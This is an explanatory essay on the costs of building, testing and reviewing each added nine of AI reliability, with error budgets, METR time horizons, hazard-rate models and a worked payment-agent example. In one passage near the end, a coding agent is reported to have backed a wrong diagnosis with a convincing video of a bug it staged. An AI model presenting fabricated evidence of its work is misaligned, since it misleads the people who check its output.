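# What each additional nine of AI reliability costs to build, to test and to review

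## What a nine of reliability is, and the three costs of adding one

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users need for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. Engineers often count it in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and so on. Companies that run large online services set reliability targets in nines, and researchers now apply the same count to artificial intelligence. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often language models, the programs behind chatbots, fail at school arithmetic problems they almost always solve.

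The number of nines is −log₁₀(p), where p is the failure rate, the probability that one use of the system, or one hour of its operation, ends in a failure. A failure rate of 0.001 gives three nines, and a success rate of 99.5% gives about 2.3. Each added nine divides the failure rate by ten, so later nines add fewer percentage points to the success rate. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 points, but it still removes nine of every ten failures.

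| Nines | Success rate | Failure rate (p) | Failures per million uses | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
| 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.76 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 52.6 minutes |
| 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5.26 minutes |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 31.5 seconds |

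The downtimes up to five nines come from Google's *Availability Table*, and the last row extends the same calculation to six nines. Failures per million and downtime measure different things. A service that is down for 53 minutes on one night of the year and a service that drops one request in 10,000 all year both have four nines, though their users would have very different experiences. Google counts requests, according to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, because a service spread around the world is nearly always up somewhere. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a target of four nines.

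Counting uses suits AI even better, because an AI system that gives a wrong answer is still running, so the failure doesn't lower its measured uptime.

### A rate needs a failure, a unit and a mix of inputs

A claim of "four nines" can be checked only after someone decides what counts as a failure, what counts as one use and which inputs the system will receive. Each decision can change the reliability figure a lot.

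A model's measured reliability depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applied three definitions of failure to the same models. The first counted only harmful answers, the second added failures to refuse, and the third added gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. The ratio between the two models' failure rates therefore changed with the definition.

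A definition also has to account for severity. In an example from Google's engineers, one bug in a contacts app stops profile pictures from loading, while another shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. A single failure rate covering both bugs is close to useless, so the usual remedy is a separate rate for each class of harm. A grader, either a person or a program, must then apply the definition to actual outputs, and graders make mistakes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates the failure from the judgement about it because human raters disagree and AI judges tend to favour long answers and answers like their own.

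The unit of a reliability figure is easy to overlook. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight controls are most likely to cause a dangerous failure at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, they suggest using the probability of failure per demand.

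The reliability of AI agents, programs that act through software tools as well as answering questions, is often measured either per step or per task. Suppose each step fails one time in 1,000, independently of the others, and a task fails if any step does. A task of 20 steps then fails with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, so three nines per step give fewer than two nines per task. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable figure for AI agents that read official hazard statements for chemicals. At the pessimistic end of its estimate, the best agent fails on 3.6% of substances, and so has only a 69% chance of getting ten in a row right.

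The mix of inputs is called the operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes it as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. In its simplest form, it lists the types of input and each type's share of use. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of use and the system fails on it at rate pᵢ, the overall failure rate is the sum of wᵢ × pᵢ over all types.

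The mix of tasks can affect the failure rate as much as the system does. Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set would see a failure rate of about 13%. The same model would fail about 41% of the time if the proportions were reversed. A benchmark score, meaning a score on a fixed public test, is a poor guide to reliability in use for the same reason. Benchmark designers often pick hard questions to expose weaknesses, and that mix doesn't match anyone's everyday work.

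A company with a running service can do better, because it has records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to use them. OpenAI took past conversations, deleted the old model's last reply, had the new model write a fresh one and counted the bad replies. When it compared these forecasts with what happened after release, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate had changed substantially between models, the method beat OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its use for measuring many nines is limited, because OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, and past conversations may not resemble what people ask of a more capable model.

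Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that these definitions carry over to AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they argue that the failure, the profile and the operating conditions are all ill-defined for agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing. The researchers instead measure properties such as whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task.

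This objection seems right about a single reliability figure for a general-purpose assistant. It is much weaker for an agent with one job, because the firm that deploys the agent can decide for itself what the field has not settled in general. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes roughly this. A bank would make its claim about one deployment only, stating how independently the agent acts, in what setting, with which permitted actions and under which controls. A new version of the model, a new tool or a weaker control can void the claim, so the bank may have to pay to gather some of its evidence again.

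Zhao gives an example of how to make such a claim, with an illustrative threshold. It covers one version of a customer-support system, one population of customers and one kind of conversation, a billing dispute. The company accepts the system only if it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of those conversations end in a serious failure. That is less than two nines of reliability, but an outsider could check the claim.

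### Building, demonstrating and reviewing

Adding a nine of reliability involves three separate costs, for building, testing and reviewing, though people who talk about "the cost of a nine" usually think of a single cost. *10x/9 Rule*, an engineer's blog post, gives a popular version of the idea, that each added nine makes a system ten times more reliable and ten times more expensive. The tenfold gain in reliability is true by definition, but the tenfold increase in expense is a rule of thumb, and as the post notes, the arithmetic of cost is not straightforward. Google's engineers warn that one improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before it. Neither figure is much use for a budget, partly because neither separates the three costs.

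One cost of adding a nine is building a system that fails less often. Google divides this cost into the extra machines that take over when others fail and the time of engineers who could have been adding features. An AI developer can also, for example, use a stronger model or more computing power for each answer.

Another cost is demonstrating that the system fails so rarely. Littlewood and Strigini treat achieving a level of reliability and validating it as different problems, and their paper is about how far validation can fall behind. A system may be that reliable without anyone being able to know it. The essay *Five Nine Problems* describes a small case where nobody knew how reliable the code was. Its author wrote code that failed whenever a 16-bit checksum, a number computed from the input, was zero. That happens once in 65,536 inputs, so the code was 99.998% correct. Colleagues reviewed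 it, and a limited run of random tests found nothing, but it failed within an hour of real use.

As a rule of thumb, a tester who judges the system only by its outputs needs about 3/p tests without a failure, on inputs drawn from the operational profile, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Three nines therefore take about 3,000 such tests, four nines take about 30,000, and each further nine multiplies the number by ten.

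Spending more on building the system makes a run without failures more likely, but it does not shorten the run required.

The remaining cost is review, in which a person checks the system's outputs before they take effect. Review doesn't change the AI system's own failure rate, but it lowers the combined failure rate of the system and the reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, which programmers found useful well before the assistants were dependable. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, whose most common worry about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its outputs.

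The cost of review depends on how many outputs people read, even if they find few failures. The benefit of review is less certain than the number of tests run. Hsu and colleagues note that the quality of human approval varies with workload, screen design and familiarity. If people approve outputs by reflex, the agent is in practice acting without oversight.

Experts' pay can fall under two of these costs, which is partly why the two are easily confused. Grading test runs before release is part of the cost of demonstration, while approving live outputs after release is part of the cost of review, even if the same expert does both.

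### A payment agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company uses an AI agent to handle 1,000,000 payment requests a year, and each wrong payment costs the company $500. Running the agent once on a test request costs $0.50 in computing. An expert paid $60 an hour then takes 5 minutes to grade the result, which adds $5. Each test therefore costs $5.50, more than 90% of which is for the expert's time.

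In this example, a failure is a payment that goes to the wrong account or for the wrong amount, and the unit is one payment request. The operational profile is the company's own mix of requests over a year, including awkward ones such as a transfer above the agent's authority, where it should stop and ask. This definition of failure is realistic enough, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models in the simulated customer-service tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran. Since the agent handles exactly a million requests a year, the table of nines also gives the expected number of wrong payments per year, which is 1,000 at three nines and 100 at four.

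The company's decisions have a natural order:

1. Choose a target. How many wrong payments a year will it accept (its error budget), given what each one loses?
2. Price the building work that would bring the agent to that level.
3. Price the tests that would demonstrate it, at $5.50 each.
4. Price the review of live payments, either on top of a reliable agent or in place of some of its nines.
5. Look for savings, above all in the number of tests and in the expert's minutes.
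6. Judge whether any affordable amount of evidence could support the claim at all. If none could, the company has to lower the target, limit what the agent may do or rely on something other than tests.

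## Choosing a target: what another nine is worth

Engineers who run large online services have long had to decide how many failures to accept, and Google has published how it decides. Its teams treat a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A team that promises 99.99% wants to beat that figure only slightly, because if the service is far more reliable than that, the company has probably given up new features or paid for extra machines it didn't need.

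In *Striving for Imperfection*, Alvidrez (2015) traces the idea to AdSense, the Google system that places adverts on other companies' websites. In 2006 a rebuilt AdSense was unstable and struggled to meet its targets. By 2009 it consistently beat them, and the team wondered whether it was performing a little too well. They built a small cluster of machines that took at most 1% of the traffic, and they put new code on it every day. If the cluster broke, engineers moved its traffic elsewhere.

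An error budget is the number of failures that a target permits. For example, a four-nines target allows a service with 2.5 million daily requests to fail 250 of them a day. Product managers set the target, usually for a quarter, and a neutral monitoring system counts the failures. Developers may release new code as long as some of the budget is left. In one of Google's examples, a service with a five-nines target has a problem that fails 0.0002% of the quarter's requests, which uses up a fifth of the budget. When the budget runs out, Google can halt releases and put more work into testing and strengthening the system. Some teams slow their releases earlier, when the budget is running low.

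Halting releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*. The same policy requires a team to investigate any single incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget. But Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a halt, the unreleased changes pile up and the next releases are almost bound to break. A company that sets its target too high will often face this problem.

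Another reason for Google to stop adding nines is that users eventually can't notice the improvement. Google measured the background error rate of internet providers and found that it is typically between 0.01% and 1%. If a service fails less often than a user's connection, the user can't tell the service's failures from the connection's, so a fifth nine on a web page is worth very little to them.

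That argument doesn't apply well to AI systems that take actions. Someone whose page fails to load will reload it without caring whose fault it was. But trying again doesn't fix a payment to the wrong account, and the loss is just as large if the user has a bad internet connection.

Error budgets carry over better, though a company needs to be able to count its failures. Alvidrez lists this among the minimum requirements. It is easy for a web server, which logs its own errors, but the payment company may learn of a wrong payment only when a customer complains. Four nines also allow it only 100 wrong payments a year, or about eight in four weeks, so two in one incident would trigger Google's 20% rule. At five nines it expects fewer than one in four weeks, and it can't tell from a count that small whether the agent has got worse.

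### What each nine saves

Google estimates the value of another nine by multiplying a service's revenue by the increase in the share of requests that succeed. Suppose a service has $1 million in revenue and every request has the same value. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% lets another 0.09% of requests succeed, which adds $900, so the fourth nine is worth paying for if it costs less than that. The fifth nine is worth $90, though it may cost far more than the fourth.

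For the payment agent, the calculation uses losses instead of revenue. If the agent handles N payments a year, fails at rate p and loses L dollars per failure, the expected yearly loss is p × N × L. Another nine cuts that loss by 90%.

| Nines | Wrong payments a year | Yearly loss | Saved by adding this nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | $5,000,000 | |
| 3 | 1,000 | $500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| 4 | 100 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
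| 5 | 10 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| 6 | 1 | $500 | $4,500 |

The yearly loss also limits what any improvement can be worth. An agent at four nines loses the company $50,000 a year, so even a perfect agent would save no more than that. If a supplier offers the fifth nine for $200,000 a year, the company can refuse without further analysis.

The savings fall tenfold at each row because the calculation assigns the same loss to every failure and adds up the losses. The thousandth wrong payment of the year costs $500, just like the first. This assumption is reasonable for many small, independent mistakes, but it can fail in several ways.

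The timing of errors matters as well as their number. Google asks its teams whether a constant low rate of failures or an occasional complete outage would be worse, since both can produce the same number of errors. The payment company can plan for 1,000 wrong payments spread over a year. If a new version of the agent misreads a common invoice format and makes all 1,000 in an afternoon, the company may run out of cash before it recovers any of the money.

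Some losses also aren't proportional to the number of failures. A customer might forgive one mistake and leave after the second, and a regulator might ignore ten complaints and open an investigation at fifty. Google's calculation leaves this out, because it counts only each failed request's own share of revenue as lost. Failures differ in severity, too. Google's engineers would take the contacts app down over the leak of private contacts, but not over the missing pictures. A company with failures as serious as the leak needs a separate calculation for them.

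### Long tasks can reward every nine

If an agent has to get n steps right in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability s, it completes the task with probability sⁿ. The longest task that it finishes at least half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(s) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each additional nine therefore allows a task about ten times longer, even though it adds fewer percentage points per step than the last one did.

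Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, build on this arithmetic to argue that progress on short tests can seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast. They gave language models a synthetic task along with the plan and facts it required, so that a model could fail only by making a mistake in execution. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

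The experiments also showed a limit of the formula, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on. This was partly because models made more mistakes once their input contained their earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to this. A rate measured on isolated steps can therefore be too optimistic for a long task, so the company should measure the rate partway through real long tasks.

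A tenfold increase in length is worth having only if there are longer tasks to do. For a task of fixed length, the value of a nine rises and then falls:

| Success per step | Steps for even odds | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 69,314 | 99.9% | 99% |

On a 100-step task, the third nine of per-step reliability raises the success rate by 54 percentage points and the fourth by less than 9. After that, each nine adds about a tenth as much as the one before, as in Google's calculation. On a 1,000-step task, the same gains come one nine later.

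The work also has to be hard to split. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, would not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. If a company can split a job into 69-step pieces, check each piece and rerun the ones that fail, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time needs two attempts per piece on average. Whether that is cheaper than another nine depends mostly on the cost of the checks.

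### Do real agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's measurements, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began those measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timing human experts on software tasks and then giving the tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The researchers found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

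Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing work that takes a human one day, it has a 25% chance of finishing work that takes two.

Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. An agent that must succeed 80% of the time can take on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. At 99% the fraction is about 1/69, at 99.9% it is about 1/693, and each further nine divides the length by ten again. Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, a user who needs one more nine on the same task has to wait about two years longer, because horizons take that long to grow tenfold.

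METR publishes horizons for both 50% and 80% success, so the model can be tested. If the model is right, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

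Ord gave the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and considered 0.25 close enough to 0.32 given the noise. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's two figures for GPT-5, which show a wider gap. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, shortly before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. After the correction, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at 5.3 hours, the ratio would be only about 0.2. Across these three agents, the ratio falls further below 0.32 as the horizon grows, but three agents are too few to establish a trend.

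Ord has since dropped the hypothesis. In January 2026 another researcher fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall over a task, and the best fit had a falling rate for every AI model. Ord concluded from this, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents do better than his original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The tasks they can complete with 99% reliability are therefore shorter than his model predicted.

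Ord calls estimates of the 99% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, deeply uncertain. Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 29 seconds, while a constant hazard rate would give two minutes. Ord notes that the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

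Researchers also disagree about what a falling rate would mean. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve fitted across many tasks cannot show that the hazard rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 2% per minute on half its tasks and 0.2% per minute on the rest. The average rate starts at 1.1%. After an hour, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average among them is about 0.66%, even though the agent has not become more reliable on any task.

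Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate were constant within every task, the tasks a model has a 50% chance of completing four times in a row would be a quarter as long as those it has a 50% chance of completing once, even if some tasks were much harder than others. Zhao cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that they are between a half and a third as long, so runs agree with each other more than a constant rate allows. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed clear signs of a falling rate, and for five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising one. This result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that runs launched at different times are independent. It could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. In METR's newer data, the answer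 depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who can predict which group a task falls into may get more reliability by choosing tasks carefully than by waiting for a better model.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian rechecked 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The chance of failure per minute can't be constant over that range.

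METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If Ord's model held, a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability would mean a horizon of about 35 minutes at 99%, and the wait for another nine would be one year instead of two. The 35-minute figure is probably too high, given how earlier agents compared with the model.

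The speed of progress is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons measured on companies' own work can differ from METR's by even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times longer than those OpenAI and Google found on their internal work. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

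A company should treat Ord's ratio as an optimistic first guess, and should not hand over tasks just because they are no longer than a published 50% horizon divided by 69. It is safer for the company to measure success on its own tasks at the length it intends to use.

### When steps fail together

The formula sⁿ also assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose each task has 100 steps, and each step fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, 63% of tasks fail. If they are concentrated in as few tasks as possible, only 1% of tasks fail. If no task has more than one failure, every task has exactly one, so all of them fail.

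In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how much two agents' failures overlap when one hands work to the other. Their main experiment covered 18,000 missions. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for one of them reduced the overlap.

If both agents have to succeed, that overlap helps. Assuming they fail equally often, the pair fails only about 5% more often than one agent alone, while independent failures would nearly double the rate. But the overlap makes the second agent a worse backup, because it tends to fail when the first one does.

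A company can set a safe target per step without knowing how its steps depend on each other. The share of tasks that fail can never exceed the number of steps multiplied by the average failure rate per step. If a 20-step task may fail once in 1,000 attempts, it is enough for each step to fail at most once in 20,000. For 100 steps at 99% reliability, this rule guarantees nothing, which matches the limit Bhardwaj and colleagues give when nothing is assumed about dependence. At 99.9%, it guarantees that at least 90% of tasks succeed, and the formula for independent steps gives 90.5%. Assuming independence therefore matters a lot for an unreliable agent but hardly at all for one that rarely fails a task.

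An agent can also gain a nine per step by noticing and repairing nine out of ten of its own mistakes, even if it makes them just as often. People may be better at this than agents. On METR's tasks, humans had about a 50% success rate at 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would leave about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that they may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he adds that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

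### The nine that ends checking

A nine can be worth far more than the failures it prevents if it lets a company stop checking every output. Suppose the payment company's expert spends 5 minutes checking each live payment, as with each test, and catches every mistake. Review then costs $5 a payment, or $5 million a year.

On cost alone, the company should check a payment only if the expected loss from leaving it unchecked is more than $5. At $500 per wrong payment, that means a failure rate above 1 in 100. At exactly two nines, the company pays $5 million a year whether it checks payments or not, so its costs don't drop suddenly when reliability passes that point. Beyond it, the savings from better reliability follow the table above.

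The value of a nine jumps when a rule sets the threshold somewhere else. Suppose the company's auditor requires review of every payment until the agent has shown four nines. At three nines the company still pays $5 million for review. At four nines it pays nothing for review and loses $50,000 to wrong payments. The fourth nine is now worth $4.95 million a year, eleven times the figure in the table. The third nine is worth nothing by itself under this rule, because the expert would have caught those mistakes anyway. A company in this position should pay for the third nine only if it plans to reach the fourth.

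AI models probably still fall short of such a threshold in many kinds of office work. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer with similar standards would have to keep checking the work, so a model that made somewhat fewer mistakes would save it less than one might expect from the lower failure rate.

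### A procedure for picking the target

The payment company can arrive at its target as follows.

1. **Sort the failures by severity.** Suppose the $500 is an average. In 95% of cases the company gets the money back and loses $100 in staff time, and in 5% a stranger keeps it, at a cost of $8,100. Some failures, such as deaths, are too grave for a target based on this kind of sum.

2. **Find the limits that other people set.** These include laws, contracts, and what customers expect or competitors offer. Google might promise business customers of its office software 99.9%, with penalties in the contract if it falls short. It gave YouTube a lower target in 2006, because the site was changing fast and new features mattered more.

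3. **Work out the next nine for each class.** At three nines overall, the company has 950 recoverable mistakes a year, costing $95,000, and 50 unrecoverable ones, costing $405,000. A tenfold cut is worth $85,500 for the recoverable mistakes and $364,500 for the others. The company might well pay for the rarer class alone, for instance by holding payments to new accounts for a day.

4. **Look for jumps.** If another nine would end compulsory review or win a contract, add that to its value. If the jump is two nines away, price both nines together.

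5. **Stop when the next nine costs more than it is worth.** The cost has to include building, testing and review, spread over the years for which the evidence will stay valid. Different uses can stop at different points. Google runs its Bigtable storage system in two versions, and the one for less demanding users can cost as little as 10–50% of the other. The payment company could likewise set a stricter target for large transfers than for small refunds.

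6. **Convert the target into a rate per step.** For an agent that works in steps, divide the permitted failure rate per task by the number of steps.

7. **Write the target down as a number of failures, with a consequence.** Four nines for all wrong payments means 100 a year, and the company should decide beforehand what it will do when it reaches 100. It could freeze changes to the agent, for example, or bring back review. An internal target should be tighter than the promise to customers. Alvidrez suggests starting a web service with 99.9% outside and 99.95% inside, which halves the permitted failures and leaves the team some warning. If the agent then stays well under its budget year after year, the company can change it more often or spend less on it.

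## What it costs to build a system that fails less often

Rules of thumb about the cost of building a nine differ widely. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that "every single nine is the same amount of work". The tenfold rule and Google's factor of 100 imply instead that each nine costs far more than the last.

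If each nine costs r times as much as the one before, the cost of the latest nine is proportional to (1/p)^(log₁₀ r), where p is the failure rate. Under Karpathy's rule, r is 1, so every nine costs the same and the total cost grows with the logarithm of 1/p. Under the tenfold rule, the cost of the latest nine is proportional to 1/p, and if r is 100, it is proportional to 1/p². The table shows the total cost so far, counting the first nine as 1.

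| Nines | Same work for each | As much as all before it | Ten times the last | 100 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 111 | 10,101 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1,111 | 1,010,101 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 11,111 | 101,010,101 |

Karpathy's rule is that each nine takes the same amount of work, but people often misreport it as saying that each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones together. *The March of Nines*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, gives the rule correctly, as workplace folklore, but then concludes that the next step for driverless cars will take as much effort as everything so far. Kelly estimates that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, has spent about $25 billion to date, and he expects it to spend another $25 billion. If Waymo had five nines and needed a sixth, the sixth would cost $5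 billion under Karpathy's rule.

The two versions are easy to confuse because they agree about the second nine, which has only one nine before it. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, writes that going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that 99.9% is "just as hard again", which could mean as hard as the second nine alone or as hard as the first two together.

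There is little evidence for any of these rules. Karpathy was drawing on five years at Tesla, and he wasn't sure whether his team had gained two nines in that time or three. He gave no figures for hours or money. Ord's estimate that AI agents gain a nine about every two years fits the same pattern in calendar time, but if developers spend more each year, each nine still costs more than the last. Google's remark is about an "incremental improvement", which may not be a whole nine, and Google offers no data to support it.

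Gorman has no data either. He cites a graph by the software writer Steve McConnell in which total effort at first falls as a team catches more defects before release, because early fixes take less work than late ones. After this initial fall, Gorman expects effort to rise without limit.

Real costs probably rise in jumps rather than smoothly. Kelly argues that a team can rarely reach the next nine by doing more of the same. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime might take new backup machines, new monitoring and a different way of organising the work. A team that has just paid for all this may find the nine after that fairly cheap.

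The choice of rule matters less for the payment agent than it appears from the table. Suppose the third nine cost $100,000 to build. Under Karpathy's rule, the fourth costs the same and pays for itself in under three months, since it saves $450,000 a year. The fifth takes 2.2 years to pay for itself and the sixth takes 22. Under the tenfold rule, the fourth nine costs $1 million and takes 2.2 years, and the fifth takes more than two centuries. The company would stop about one nine earlier if it believed the tenfold rule, but would stop soon either way, because each nine saves a tenth as much as the last. The rule matters far more to a company whose agent can take on ever longer tasks, because each nine may then be worth as much as the one before.

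### Why debugging slows down

Finding failures does get about ten times harder with each nine. A team that tests a program until it fails, fixes the cause and starts again has to run an average of about 1/p inputs to find the next failure, where p is the probability that the program fails on a given input.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli show how this affects a project. They used data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs one by one from six programs. The failure probabilities below are for a program called A1.

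| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input | Nines | Average inputs until the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9803 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1068 | 0.97 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.002602 | 2.58 | 384 |
| 4 | 0.002104 | 2.68 | 475 |
| 5 | 0.001176 | 2.93 | 850 |
| 6 | 0.0007659 | 3.12 | 1,306 |

Fixing the second and third bugs added about 2.6 nines of reliability, and the next three fixes together added half a nine. This drop is expected because bugs that affect many inputs usually show up early, so testers fix them first and are left with bugs that each affect very few inputs.

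Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these probabilities. On that line, each repair divides the failure rate by about four, so adding a nine takes about 1.6 repairs, however many nines the program already has. If repairs were the only cost, Karpathy's rule would hold exactly. But each repair also makes the wait for the next failure about four times as long, so the cost of finding bugs follows the tenfold rule. Both rules can apply to the same project, depending on whether fixing or finding bugs takes up most of the budget.

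Butler and Finelli extended the line to the level that flight controls need, which they took to be one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, that is a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A1 would reach that level after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years of testing at the program's normal speed. This estimate is optimistic, because the fitted line is about three times too low by the sixth repair.

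The other five programs improved at very different speeds and would need between 9 and 58 repairs. Yet for all six, the wait for the last bug was between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A program that improves quickly needs fewer repairs, but its last bug takes about as long to find, because that wait depends mainly on the target.

Faster testing shortens the wait for the next failure, but the wait still grows at the same rate as the system becomes more reliable. Butler and Finelli also considered a slow system that receives one input a minute. Even with testing at 1,000 times normal speed, finding A1's last bug would take 42 years. An AI developer can shorten the wait by running thousands of tests at once, but must still pay for each one. At $5.50 a test, the payment company would spend about $5,500 to find one more failure at three nines, $55,000 at four and $550,000 at five.

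Live use also reveals failures. At four nines the agent makes about 100 wrong payments a year, which cost $500 each, and the company can learn from every one it hears about. Finding bugs this way is far cheaper than testing, but nobody should rely on it when a failure could kill someone.

AI tools are making repairs to ordinary software cheaper. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a system that turns customers' support messages into proposed code fixes. People review every fix, and he knows of no false positives so far. He also finds that he can test more thoroughly in an hour of work than before. But an agent once gave him a wrong diagnosis, supported by a convincing video of a bug it had staged in an artificial browser, so someone still has to check. Savings like Luu's lower the cost of every nine, but each added nine still requires ten times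 as many inputs per failure.

It is less clear how well the fitted line describes repairs to an AI model. A programmer can correct the code that caused a bug, but a developer who retrains a model or rewrites its instructions may fix many related failures at once or cause new ones, and has to test again to find out which.

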